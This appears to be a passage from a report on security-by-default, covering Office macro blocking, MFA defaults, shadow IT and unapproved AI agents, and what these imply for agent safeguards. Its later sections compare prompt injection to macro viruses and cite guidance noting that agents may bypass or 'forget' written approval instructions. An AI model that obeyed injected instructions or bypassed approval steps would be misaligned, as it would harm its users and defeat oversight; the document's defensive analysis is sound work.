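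The warning also failed to stop Melissa, as Dormann (2016) pointed out in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?* His article, written for CERT/CC, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed how each version of Office had warned its users.

Office 2000 was much stricter. By default, it ran only macros digitally signed by a trusted source and disabled the rest, according to Gutfleisch and colleagues. Dormann likewise reports that the new dialog box had no button for enabling macros. His test used a Word document, though, and other Office programs may have had a different default.

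Accounts differ over when Microsoft relaxed this rule. Gutfleisch and colleagues date one-click enabling to Office 2007, which made "Disable all macros with notification" the default. Dormann's screenshots show that enabling a macro in Office 2007 still took three clicks, the last two on a screen that described the risk. The single "Enable Content" button arrived in Office 2010, with no visible explanation of the risk. Dormann's account, the more detailed of the two, implies that Microsoft loosened the safeguard in two stages. He suggested that the company wanted to simplify the choices and show fewer dialog boxes, but he called the 2010 design "a step backwards" for security.

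| Version | What happened when a user opened a document with an unsigned macro | What the user had to do to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Word 6 | Automatic macros ran without a warning | Nothing |
| Word 97 | A warning appeared, with "Disable Macros" preselected | Click "Enable Macros" |
| Office 2000 to 2003 | Office disabled the macro and said so | Change the security settings first |
| Office 2007 | Office disabled the macro and showed a bar with an "Options" button | Click "Options", select "Enable this content", click "OK" |
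| Office 2010 and 2013 | Office disabled the macro and showed a bar with an "Enable Content" button | Click "Enable Content" |
| After the 2022 change, for files from the internet | Office blocked the macro and showed a "Learn More" button | Save the file, open its properties, tick "Unblock" |

Office disabled unsigned macros by default in every version from 2000 onwards. Over two decades, however, users went from having to change their settings to get past this safeguard to needing only a single click. Someone who recorded only whether the safeguard was on would have missed this change.

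Attacks rose and fell roughly in step with these defaults. Macro viruses declined after 2000, when Office had become stricter, and returned in the 2010s, after the single button appeared. In June 2016, CISA's *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* warned of a resurgence. But other explanations fit the same dates. Molyett's *Macro intruders sneaking past office* credits the decline to users who had learned to disable macros. Check Point Research argues that crime had become a business by then, and that criminals gave up on macros because macros couldn't record keystrokes or steal card numbers. Criminals returned to them after realising that a macro only had to download another program to do those things.

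In Office 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a policy that blocked macros in files from the internet. It was off by default, and Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* observed that small businesses and home users found it hard to turn on. Some small firms can't use it, because, as Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* states, such policies work only in the enterprise edition of its Office apps and not in the business edition. For six years the stronger protection was opt-in and favoured organisations with their own IT departments. Check Point Research argued for blocking macros by default, using the example of a hypothetical 17-year-old with a free antivirus program and no security staff. She depended on Microsoft for protection because no one else could change what Word did on her computer.

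### Did people heed the warning?

Gutfleisch and colleagues tested the one-click design on 36 people in Germany, who thought they were helping to measure the speed of a new Outlook plug-in. Each participant played an executive assistant at a chemical company and worked through 14 emails using Office 2019. Eight of the emails had attachments containing macros, and four of those were phishing emails. None of the tasks required a macro, and the briefing mentioned that the company had recently had a security breach.

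Of the 36 participants, 23 (63.9%) enabled at least one macro, and 17 did so in a phishing email. People who rated their own computer skills highly did no better. Nobody clicked the warning to find out more.

Most participants had seen the warning. Afterwards, 31 said they had noticed both messages Office displayed, and 28 said they understood the warning. But interviews showed that 26 had either seen no risk in clicking or not understood the message. About a quarter believed they had to enable macros to get on with the task. Eleven admitted to clicking instinctively or out of habit, and four mistook the warning for a request to enable macros. One man assumed the IT department had already filtered out anything dangerous.

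The layout made these mistakes more likely. Before the macro warning, Office 2019 showed a similar yellow bar with an "Enable Editing" button, which users had to click to fill in a document. After clicking that button to do their work, many people also clicked the one in the macro warning. Six participants complained about the earlier bar or found it confusing, and one asked how enabling editing differed from enabling content.

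The sample was small and unrepresentative. Gutfleisch and colleagues recruited through their personal networks, three quarters of the participants were men, and nobody was older than 38. Even if the 36 participants had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie between about 48% and 78%. The participants were also playing a role on someone else's computer, where a mistake had no consequences for them. They all saw the same warning, so the experiment can't show how many would have enabled macros under the stricter design of Office 2000.

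The safeguard reached every user, but the experiment suggests that it was a poor one. It stopped the macro from running by default, but a busy user could still run it by clicking a button, and she had no easy way to judge the risk. Dormann proposed taking that decision away from most users. He argued that if only ten people in an organisation of 10,000 need macros, it makes no sense to let the other 9,990 run them.

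### The 2022 block

Microsoft announced on 7 February 2022 that Office would block macros for all users in files from the internet, including email attachments. Office would identify these files by the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to them. Microsoft said it would also remove the button for enabling macros in these files, because criminals were luring people into clicking it.

Despite the block, macros still ran if a publisher the organisation trusted had signed them, if the file was in a folder marked as trusted, or if the user had clicked "Enable Content" in that document before the change. The block applied only to Windows, so it did not protect people using Office on a Mac.

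Microsoft began sending the change to customers on its preview channel on 12 April 2022. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* reported that Microsoft withdrew the change from its main release channel in July, citing feedback. The company called the withdrawal temporary and reminded administrators that they could still use the 2016 policy. It then clarified its instructions for files in SharePoint and on shared drives, and restarted the release on 27 July. Businesses on the slowest update schedule received the block on 10 January 2023, 11 months after the announcement. Microsoft Project, the suite's planning program, didn't get it until August 2024.

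Comments under Microsoft's announcement give some idea of the trouble the change caused. One customer, whose business produced Excel reports, wrote that clients raised the problem every day. Another had bought a certificate for signing macros so that clients' IT departments would be more willing to trust the firm's financial model. These are anecdotes, but in the second the new default improved practice at a firm that hadn't signed its macros before. The first customer had built a business on the old default, and Microsoft had to deal with many years of such habits when it finally changed the setting.

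### Did the block drive attackers away from macros?

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reported that attackers' use of macros in email fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. According to Computer Weekly, just under 70 campaigns used Office's main macro language in October and about 21 did in June. Campaigns using Windows shortcut files, which can start a malicious program when clicked, rose by 1,675% from a low base. An increase of that size would turn four campaigns into 71.

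The fall came before the general release on 27 July. The new block had by then reached at most preview customers and some of those on the main channel, so it can't have caused the fall by stopping macros on most people's computers. Attackers may have changed their methods in advance because of the February announcement. Microsoft had also disabled an older kind of Excel macro by default in January 2022, as Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* (2022) noted. Proofpoint's total includes those macros, so part of the fall may reflect that earlier change.

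Chance and individual gangs also affected the figures. Proofpoint acknowledged that a single large group could affect its data, and attributed a jump in the older Excel macros in March 2022 mainly to the group behind Emotet, a program that criminals used to break into computers. Campaigns with ordinary macros also rose slightly in March and April, after the announcement, before falling in May and June. Perhaps attackers were using the method while it still worked, but monthly counts this small would vary anyway. The comparison begins in October 2021, when Microsoft announced the Excel change, so it doesn't show whether macro use was already falling. Microsoft had also given antivirus programs a way to watch what macros did as they ran, which may have made macros less useful to criminals.

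The file types that attackers switched to are better evidence of why they gave up macros than the timing is. Many moved to container files, which hold other files. When someone downloads a container, Windows puts the Mark of the Web on the container but not necessarily on the document inside, so Office may not detect that the document came from the internet. Of the 15 groups that Proofpoint had seen using one common type of container, more than half had started after January 2022. At least ten groups had started using shortcut files since February. Attackers who had lost interest in macros for an unrelated reason would have had less need to choose files that evaded this check.

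Data from outside the security industry support the same conclusion. *Cyber Threat Actors Evading MOTW for Malware Delivery*, by the US non-profit CIS, reported a 173% increase in cases involving container files from 2021 to 2022. CIS thought the change was still limited to a small number of attackers.

In a 2023 follow-up, Proofpoint described a "monumental shift" in criminals' behaviour and attributed it largely to Microsoft's block. Attackers were trying one method after another, and no single method had replaced macros. Having to experiment made criminals' work harder and probably drove some of them out. But Proofpoint sells protection against both the old and new methods, and it counts email campaigns rather than victims. It also reported that the new methods were still leading to infections, including ransomware, which locks up an organisation's files until it pays. The defaults probably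 pushed attackers away from macros, with part of the shift coming before the defaults took effect. How much they reduced the total harm from malicious email is unknown.

### What carries over to agents

A macro virus works much like a prompt injection. In both, the software treats part of a document as commands and carries them out with the reader's access to files and email. The Melissa virus needed Word and Outlook to work together, and an agent that can read content in one program and act in another gives an attacker a similar route.

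The experiment on macro warnings is relevant to human approval, one of the main safeguards for agents. An employee who approves an agent's harmless requests all day may approve a harmful one as quickly as the participants clicked the second yellow bar. An approval step will probably work better if it appears rarely and looks different from routine messages. Gutfleisch and colleagues didn't study agents, though, and a request to send a particular email to a particular person is easier to judge than a request to "enable content".

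Microsoft tightened the default macro setting slowly, which also supports the concern that people come to depend on a feature before anyone restricts it. Firms had built their work around macros by the time Microsoft blocked them, and their complaints delayed the change even though Microsoft had recommended it to administrators for years.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI agents. A macro is fixed code in an identifiable part of a file, so Office can find it, check where the file came from and who signed it, and refuse to run it while still displaying the document. Most people lose nothing, because they never needed the macro. A prompt injection has no separate part to block. An agent that summarises a customer's complaint has to read what the customer wrote, so it couldn't do the job if the vendor blocked all text from outside the organisation.

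A vendor could still use origin in a different way, by letting an agent read a stranger's email but stopping it from sending files or deleting anything afterwards unless a person agrees. That would, however, bring back the approval button and people's habit of clicking it.

The macro block took nine months to get from preview customers to the slowest business channel because Office ran on customers' own computers. A vendor can change a cloud agent's settings much faster, but it could also withdraw a safer setting just as quickly if customers complained, as Microsoft did with the macro block for a few weeks in July 2022.

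## What happened when safeguards were switched on by default?

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is a better test of safeguard defaults than the macro block because Microsoft published how many people used it when it cost extra, after it became free, and after it was turned on by default. It is also a close precedent for bundling, since a suite vendor protected customers who had done nothing about the danger themselves. But nearly all the figures come from the vendors, and they cover sign-ins by people rather than agents.

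### Microsoft turns on MFA

According to Microsoft, only 0.7% of the monthly users of its sign-in service for organisations used MFA in 2017. The company made MFA free for every customer in 2018, but a year later the share had reached just 1.8%, so price can't have been the only obstacle. Weinert (2020), who worked on identity security at Microsoft, wrote in *Introducing security defaults* that on the most optimistic measure about 9% of organisations' users ever encountered MFA.

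In October 2019 Microsoft introduced "security defaults", a free set of sign-in rules that it began turning on in new tenants. Under these rules, everyone in a tenant must register for MFA, and older sign-in methods that can't require a second proof of identity are blocked. More than 80% of new tenants left the rules on.

Microsoft began extending the rules to existing tenants in 2022. According to *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022), administrators saw a prompt when signing in and could accept the rules, postpone them for up to 14 days or refuse them. Once the rules were on, users had 14 days to register. More than 94% of these tenants kept the rules on.

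Existing tenants may have accepted the rules more readily than new ones because Microsoft picked tenants that had little to lose. Microsoft says it turns the rules on automatically only in tenants that have no premium licence, have written no sign-in policies of their own and aren't using older sign-in methods. Opting out doesn't always mean weaker protection. Only a few hundred of the first 65,000 or so tenants opted out, and most did so to use Conditional Access, Microsoft's paid tool for writing one's own sign-in rules.

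MFA use rose from 1.8% of users in 2019 to just over 37% in November 2023. Microsoft attributed more than half of that 37% to security defaults, so up to 18% of users had MFA by some other route, about ten times the 2019 share. The pandemic's changes to working life had pushed firms towards MFA anyway, and some tenants with the default would presumably have adopted MFA without it. The default probably had a large effect, but not as large as the full rise suggests.

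Many customers still didn't use MFA. The Record's *Microsoft says MFA adoption remains low, only 22% among enterprise customers* reported a rate of 22% for 2021, and ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* reported 41% for 2024, five years after the default was introduced. Security defaults suited small, simple tenants, and larger organisations had to set up their own protections.

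### What does "80% fewer compromises" compare?

In 2022 Weinert wrote that organisations with security defaults had 80% fewer account break-ins than "the overall tenant population". Microsoft repeated the 80% figure in 2023, but compared them with "tenants without security defaults", which is a different claim. Suppose half of all tenants have security defaults and their break-in rate is a fifth of the overall average. The other half must then have 1.8 times the average, so the rate for tenants with the defaults is 89% lower than for those without. Both claims could be true at different dates, but Microsoft didn't explain how it counted.

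The tenants also differ in ways other than the default, and a difference in size alone could produce a gap as large as Microsoft's. If every account had a 0.5% chance of compromise in a year, with or without the default, about 2.5% of tenants with five accounts would suffer at least one compromise, compared with 63% of tenants with 200 accounts. If only the small tenants had the default, a count of affected tenants would show a 96% reduction even though the default had no effect. Counting compromises per account would avoid this mistake, but Microsoft didn't say whether it did so.

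A tenant's age matters because new tenants got the default first. They have had less time to accumulate forgotten accounts and leaked passwords, and some are free trials with little to steal.

Differences in licences and software could bias the comparison in either direction. Microsoft's automatic rollout skipped tenants that were using older sign-in methods, and Weinert reported that disabling those methods is associated with a 67% lower risk of compromise. The tenants without the default therefore include many easy targets, which makes the default look more effective than it is. They also include firms with premium licences and strict rules of their own, which makes the default look less effective than it is. Weinert's observation that firms with no IT staff are often the most vulnerable to begin with also suggests that the comparison understates the default's effect.

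Researchers with Microsoft's records could run a fairer test by comparing tenants created just before and just after the default began. They could also use the gradual rollout of 2022 to compare tenants that already had the rules with similar ones that did not yet have them.

### How much does MFA itself prevent?

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the protection from MFA directly. All of them, including Weinert, worked at Microsoft. They started with accounts that showed suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and that specialists had reviewed by hand. The specialists confirmed that 1,525 accounts with MFA and 15,195 without it had been compromised.

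The specialists saw only a small part of the whole, so Meyer and colleagues used random samples of accounts to estimate what share of all compromises they had caught. They then scaled up:

estimated compromises = confirmed compromises ÷ share caught.

The share was about 2.6% for accounts with MFA and 0.2% for accounts without it, which gave roughly 59,000 and 7.1 million compromises. As a proportion of all accounts in each group, that is 0.0079% and 1.0071%, so the reduction in risk is

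1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 ≈ 99.2%.

The estimated reduction depends heavily on the scaling. The percentages imply that the two groups of accounts were about the same size, so if the specialists had caught an equal share of compromises in both, the reduction would have been about 91%. The comparison also has the same weakness as the 80% figure, because organisations that use MFA may be more careful in other ways.

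A second analysis partly avoids that problem. Meyer and colleagues looked at accounts with leaked passwords and found 7,861 with MFA where an attacker had definitely tried the password. Because all of these accounts were attacked, differences in how attractive they were as targets matter less. MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks, and about 113 succeeded. It failed 1.66% of the time when the second proof was a text message and just under 1% of the time when it was Microsoft's authenticator app.

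Tenants with the default had only 80% fewer compromises, which is surprising if MFA stops about 99% of attacks. Part of the gap may be because users had 14 days to register, and because Microsoft asks ordinary users for a second proof only when it judges that necessary. The differences between tenants may explain the rest.

Microsoft has since made the default stricter. *Update to security defaults* (Gupta, 2024) announced the end of the 14-day delay, starting with tenants created from December 2024. *Entra News #165* (Fernando and Fernando, 2026) reports that Microsoft began making passkeys, which replace the password with a device the user holds, the default in September 2026 and will stop providing text-message codes in February 2027. A customer who accepted the default in 2019 and never looked at it again will have received each improvement.

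### Google enrols 150 million people

Google's case concerns personal accounts. In 2018, Google engineer Grzegorz Milka told a security conference that fewer than 10% of active accounts used two-step verification, Google's name for MFA. In 2021, Google began enrolling people automatically. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that Google had enrolled over 150 million people and seen a 50% decrease in compromised accounts "among those users".

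That wording suggests that Google compared the same people before and after, but 9to5Google quoted the company as comparing them with "those not enrolled". A before-and-after comparison could reflect a general change in attacks that year. If Google instead compared enrolled users with everyone else, the result could reflect differences between the two groups, because Google had enrolled only accounts that were already suitably set up, according to HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022).

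The 50% is consistent with the 99% that Meyer and colleagues found. Google was already challenging suspicious sign-ins, so many attacks on people without two-step verification were failing anyway. A new default adds less protection where an older safeguard already stops some of the same attacks.

### From a default to a requirement

The vendors have gone beyond defaults and made multi-factor authentication (MFA) mandatory for administrator accounts, which can change settings for a whole tenant. In October 2024 Microsoft began requiring MFA on the websites where customers manage Azure, its cloud computing service. It told customers that there was "no way to opt out", though those with complex set-ups could postpone until 30 September 2025. Microsoft reported that the requirement had reached all Azure tenants in March 2025.

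The equivalent website for Microsoft 365 followed in stages from February 2025. Nobody has been able to sign in there without MFA since 9 February 2026, according to the schedule Microsoft (2026) sent to customers.

The multifactor authentication (MFA) requirement took longer to reach tools that manage Azure through typed commands or scripts. Microsoft's *Enable multifactor authentication for your Azure tenant by October 1, 2025* described a gradual rollout that customers could postpone until July 2026. In March 2026, a customer posting as AzureTest04 (2026) asked in *Question About Azure MFA Phase 2 Enforcement Behavior* why these tools still weren't requiring MFA. This is one person's experience, and the requirement doesn't apply to someone who only reads data.

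Google has moved more slowly with Google Cloud, its cloud computing service. It first planned to require MFA from all users during 2025. It later scheduled the requirement for the last quarter of 2025 for business accounts that sign in with a Google password, and has since moved that date to 15 September 2026. It still hasn't set a date for firms that sign in through another company's service. Google Workspace administrators have a separate rule that they can't bypass, according to Google's *About 2SV enforcement for admins*.

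These delays occurred even in cloud services. Some customers had written scripts that signed in with an employee's name and password, and a script can't approve a sign-in on a phone. Microsoft exempts accounts made for software and advises customers to switch their scripts to those accounts. The MFA requirement therefore gives firms a reason to stop running software under an employee's name, which is also good practice for agents. But MFA doesn't protect the exempt accounts, so they need other limits.

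### A firewall and a storage lock

Windows XP came with a firewall, which blocks connections that the computer didn't start, but Microsoft left it off by default and put the switch deep in the network settings. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread by connecting directly to Windows computers and exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had patched less than four weeks earlier. A firewall would have blocked the worm. A year later, Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a free update to XP that turned the firewall on. When a program tried to accept connections, Windows prompted the user to choose whether to allow it.

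The earlier opt-in rate and the effect of the change are both known far less precisely than the MFA figures. Service Pack 2 also added memory protections and a strong push towards automatic updates, and attackers were already turning to email and web pages, which this kind of firewall doesn't block. Even with the firewall on by default, the Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, partly by spreading inside networks where firms had opened the firewall to share files.

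Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets were private, but customers kept making them public by mistake. In 2018 Amazon added a setting that blocks public access regardless of other permissions, and in April 2023 it began turning the setting on for all new buckets. Buckets that customers created on Amazon's website already had it on, so the change mainly affected buckets created by programs. Customers who want public files, such as website images, can turn the setting off.

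Amazon did not change the settings on existing buckets. This avoided breaking anyone's website, but a count of exposed buckets would mix new ones with years of old ones, so it would be a poor measure of how well the default works.

### When protection stayed optional

Microsoft Power Apps lets organisations build simple applications and public websites, called portals, with little programming. In 2021 the security company UpGuard found that portals had exposed about 38 million records, some with US Social Security numbers or personal details from Covid-19 contact tracing. According to SiliconANGLE (2021), this happened because, by default, anyone could read an affected application's data through a programming interface without a password. Organisations had to turn on a setting to prevent this. Microsoft was among the organisations that had exposed data.

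UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June. Five days later Microsoft closed the case because the behaviour was "by design", according to ITPro's *Microsoft Power Apps misconfiguration exposes 38 million records*. Microsoft later released a checking tool and planned to turn the protection on by default.

Outsiders could have read the 38 million records, but nobody has shown that thieves took them. Microsoft told Jercich, in *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*, that only a small subset of customers had set up their portals this way, and that its main design tool had strong privacy settings by default. The share of portals that leaked may have been low. Still, the 47 organisations that UpGuard notified, including public health bodies and Microsoft itself, had made the same mistake, which suggests that the default was more to blame than careless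 staff.

Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for businesses, offered MFA but let customers decide whether to use it. From April 2024, a criminal group used stolen passwords, some of them several years old, to take data from customers' accounts. iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* reported that the campaign targeted accounts without MFA and may have affected as many as 165 organisations. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* named Santander and Ticketmaster among the victims. That June, CyberScoop reported that Snowflake was "developing a plan to require" MFA, and the company later made it the default for people using new accounts.

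These thefts don't show how much MFA would have helped, because there is no count of Snowflake customers who used it and avoided theft. But they closely fit the leaked-password results, since the attackers already had the passwords and got into accounts that required nothing else.

The two cases also show that bundling and safe defaults don't always go together. Microsoft sold Power Apps alongside its suite but shipped it with the weaker default, while Amazon sells its storage separately with a strong one. A suite's safeguards can also cover a standalone product. Microsoft's security defaults apply to outside applications that employees open with their Microsoft account, so a firm could buy a separate agent and still get MFA.

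Microsoft still makes some protection optional. *Securing our future* (Microsoft, 2026) recommends Baseline Security Mode, a free set of stricter settings for Microsoft 365. The company describes the mode as "secure-by-default", but customers have to enable it. When MFA was free but optional, fewer than one user in ten had it.

### What did the successful defaults have in common?

The defaults that lasted caused little disruption, largely because the vendors chose where to apply them. Microsoft skipped tenants that still used the old sign-in methods, and Amazon changed only new buckets. The macro block, by contrast, affected firms that relied on macros. This selection partly explains the high retention rates. If Microsoft had turned on security defaults in every tenant in 2022, probably far fewer than 94% would have kept them.

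They also let people with unusual needs opt out. XP's firewall let users allow one program and keep blocking the rest. Security defaults were less flexible, because a tenant had to accept all the rules or none. For example, if a dental practice had an old scanner that emailed X-rays by a method the rules block, it would have to replace the scanner, pay for Conditional Access or turn off all the rules, including MFA. *Microsoft Entra Security Defaults Adds Individual Controls For MFA And Authentication Protection* (Nair, 2026) describes a limited Microsoft trial in which administrators can switch four rules on and off separately, so the practice could keep both MFA and its scanner.

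Microsoft has added ready-made policies for customers with premium licences. Each policy starts in a trial mode that records what it would have done without enforcing it, and Microsoft turns it on later unless the administrator objects. Customers had 90 days to review the policies in 2023. By August 2026 the minimum was 30 days, according to *Managed Policies* (2026), so administrators now have less time to find the exceptions they need.

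When a firm makes an exception by replacing a vendor's rule with its own, it may create a gap that the vendor's rule didn't have. *81 million login attempts hit Microsoft 365 accounts as hackers try password-spraying* (Collins, 2026) reported that attackers had got past MFA and into several accounts by exploiting badly configured Conditional Access policies.

Finally, each default was a simple rule that suited most customers. A vendor needs to know almost nothing about a firm to decide that its staff should prove who they are, or that strangers shouldn't be able to connect to its computers. It was harder to choose a default for Power Apps portals, because some existed to publish information. Keeping information private until the owner chose to publish it was still a workable rule, and Microsoft eventually adopted it.

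These conditions come from a few cases, and vendors probably turned on the easiest safeguards first. The conditions are a reasonable guide to which agent safeguards could spread by default, but meeting them doesn't guarantee success.

### Which agent safeguards would suit a default?

| Safeguard | Disruption if on by default | Need for exceptions | One rule for most firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Low if the account arrives with the agent | Rare | Yes, a separate account for each agent |
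| Logging | Low for staff, though storage can cost money | Some, for private or legally protected work | Yes, a record of every action |
| Human approval | Depends on how often the agent asks | Common, for routine tasks | Partly, for actions that are hard to undo |
| Limits on what an agent may read | High if the vendor guesses wrong | In almost every team | No |

Agent identity is the safeguard most like MFA. A vendor can create a separate account for each new agent without the employee noticing. Microsoft already has the parts in its suite, and its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes managed identities for agents. Existing agents that run under an employee's name would be harder to move to separate accounts, like the scripts that delayed mandatory MFA for cloud administrators.

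A vendor also needs to know little about the customer to provide logging, because it can record which file an agent opened without knowing whether the agent should have opened it. That makes logging a good default, but a limited one, since someone at the firm still has to read the log, and by then the agent has already acted.

Vendors can't use one simple rule to decide what data an agent may read. An agent for the payroll team needs the salary spreadsheet, but one for the sales team doesn't. If the vendor blocks the file for everyone, payroll has to ask for an exception, and so does every other department with sensitive files. If the vendor follows existing permissions, nothing breaks, but files that were already overshared stay that way. In its *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) leaves this work to customers, advising organisations to reduce oversharing and limit access according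 to how sensitive the data is.

A vendor could still set a narrower default, such as keeping agents out of any file labelled confidential. That rule is simple and would disrupt few people, but it protects only labelled files. The small firms that gained most from automatic MFA are probably the least likely to label their files.

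## What happens when staff adopt separate tools on their own?

Whether a bundled agent helps or harms safety practice depends on what the firm would have had without it. One possibility is a standalone agent. If the organisation decides to use one and reviews its security, the safeguards can be better than a suite's defaults. But if an employee downloads one and starts working with it, the IT department may never find out, and there may be no safeguards.

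### What a security review checks

For ordinary business software, a reviewer typically asks where the seller stores customer data, who can see it, whether staff can sign in with company accounts and what the contract terms are for a breach. An agent needs further checks because it acts on what it reads. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator on a free standalone agent, covers much of what a careful reviewer would want to know, though it wasn't written for purchasing departments.

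IMDA advises a firm to decide which files and programs the agent needs, give it its own account, and accept add-ons only from trusted publishers. The firm should set pass/fail criteria before testing. In some tests, the tester asks the agent to do things it shouldn't be able to do, such as open a forbidden file. In another, the tester tells the agent to "clean up the folder" and checks that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting files. The tester should also refuse approval to see what the agent does next, and check whether it obeys instructions hidden in outside material. IMDA prefers approval steps that the surrounding system enforces, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction to ask first.

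A firm that did all this would have limited permissions, human approval and testing in place before anyone relied on the agent. These safeguards would start as early as a vendor's defaults and would probably suit the firm better.

There seem to be no reliable public figures on how long such reviews take, but agents change so quickly that even a short review can be a problem. According to IMDA, OpenClaw's developers released more than 100 updates between its launch in November 2025 and 27 April 2026, or nearly 20 a month. A firm that spent a month on its review would therefore approve a version almost 20 updates old. It could keep that version and miss later security fixes, or accept updates that nobody had reviewed. If it accepts them, its standalone agent starts to resemble a bundled one, because it can gain new powers without the firm making a further decision.

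### How IT departments learned to live with unapproved software

Employees brought their own tools to work long before AI, a practice known as shadow IT. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes two academic studies of it. One, a review of 107 earlier studies, concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much of it their companies have. The other followed 27 unapproved systems after their discovery. The firms phased out some, replaced others and kept the rest, officially assigning them to either the IT department or the business unit. This second study could only cover systems that somebody had found.

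Many IT departments first tried to ban personal phones and consumer cloud services. This left employees with no approved way to do the same work, so firms began to pair bans with alternatives. In 2012, for example, IBM let staff work on their own phones but barred them from using Dropbox, a file-sharing service, and offered an in-house alternative. Other firms bought business versions of the products their staff already liked, or installed software that could erase company data from a lost phone.

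Central sign-on made it easier for companies to approve outside applications. An employee signs in to the application with her company account, and the company's sign-in service confirms who she is. The administrator can then require MFA, see which applications people use and cut off access for someone who leaves.

Companies began banning tools again when generative AI arrived. Samsung forbade generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model of staff bringing their own AI to work, in which a ban left nearly as much risk as the baseline policy. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is consistent with what happened with phones and file sharing.

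Central sign-on may control agents less effectively than it controlled cloud services. An outside service must request access to read a company mailbox, and Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommends requiring administrator approval when the permissions are sensitive. An agent installed on a laptop can open the files stored there without requesting access from the suite.

### How much unapproved AI is there?

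The best independent survey, which Gallup conducted among 23,717 US employees in February 2026, doesn't ask about unapproved tools directly. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that half of the employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 41% said their organisation had adopted it. HR Dive reported that Gallup had seen a similar pattern in an earlier survey and suggested that some employees were using personal tools or didn't know what their employer had adopted. The nine-point difference isn't an estimate of unapproved use, though, because it misses people who use their own tools at a firm that also provides some.

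A 2025 global study of 48,000 people, which Canale and Soulis cite, came closer. It found that 58% of employees regularly used AI at work, with 70% using free public tools and 42% using tools from their employer. It also found that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. People who hide their use from an employer may also hide it from a survey, so the true figures could be higher.

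Commercial surveys have produced very different results, partly because they measured different things. MarketingProfs reported that Cybernews, a security publication, asked about tools the employer hadn't approved. The careers website Resume Now asked about tools workers had found for themselves, which an employer might well allow, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* describes a survey by the computer maker Lenovo about use without IT oversight. Veeam, which sells data protection, surveyed organisations rather than individual workers, according to Gibson (2026) in *Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis*.

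| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | 59% use AI tools their employer hasn't approved |
| Lenovo, December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 employees of organisations with at least 1,000 workers, in 12 countries | Up to a third use AI without IT oversight |
| Resume Now, May 2026 | 1,020 workers | 76% have used AI tools they found themselves |
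| Veeam, published September 2026 | Organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 67% say staff create autonomous AI workflows that IT can't fully track |

Only the Veeam survey is clearly about agents, and Veeam profits if customers worry about agents. The other surveys mix agents with chatbots, which can leak what an employee pastes in but can't delete her files.

Staff also don't always keep their use of unapproved tools secret. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about and supported it, and senior managers were among the most likely to use such tools. An IT department listing the tools in use might learn more by asking team leaders than by searching the network.

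Fortune (2025) reported an MIT study in which only 40% of companies had bought official AI subscriptions, while employees at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal tools. The second figure is widely repeated and easy to misread, because it counts companies rather than people. If 5% of employees used personal tools, independently of one another, a company of 100 people would have a 99% chance of employing at least one user. The study was also fairly small, drawing on interviews at 52 organisations and answers from 153 senior leaders.

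Telemetry, data that software collects automatically, does not rely on people to report their own behavior accurately. The security company Reco found that four in five of the AI tools it observed ran without IT oversight, and that small companies averaged 414 unapproved tools per 1,000 employees (Adebayo, 2026, *Shadow AI is already inside your company*). At that rate, a firm with 20 employees would have about eight. Reco sells products for controlling such tools, and companies that monitor for them may not be typical.

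Canale and Soulis also cite a vendor's data from nearly 10,000 software developers' computers. About half had at least one MCP server, a program that connects an agent to tools or data, and 43% ran two or more AI coding programs. Some of the MCP servers were missing from the company's central inventory, but the cited data don't include the number. Developers are unusually keen users of agents, so these figures are weak evidence of what happens in an accounts department.

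Counting agents is difficult even with access to the computer they run on. Canale and Soulis tested this on one workstation with 12 purpose-built agents and nine harmless workloads. Rules that looked only for agent-like behaviour, such as connecting to a remote service and running commands, also flagged ordinary programs that did the same. Their own detector checked whether the remote service was an AI provider. It raised no false alarms on those programs and found every agent in most of the five runs. But in about two scans out of three it missed an agent that connected only occasionally, and it also missed some that ran very briefly. Coverage measurements that rely on such scans will tend to leave out unprotected agents.

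Canale and Soulis expect the problem to grow because agents can build further tools, some of which are agents too. In their model, the number of tools grows exponentially once they multiply faster than the organisation retires them. For example, if 100 tools produce 20 more each month and the organisation retires ten, the total grows by 10% a month and doubles in just over seven months, provided both rates hold. They present this as an argument, and nobody seems to have measured either rate.

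The harm from these tools is also poorly measured. In IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which Canale and Soulis cite, the average breach cost $670,000 more at organisations where shadow AI was widespread. Unapproved tools may have caused some of that difference, but organisation size may also explain part of it, because large organisations probably have both more unapproved tools and more expensive breaches.

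### OpenClaw

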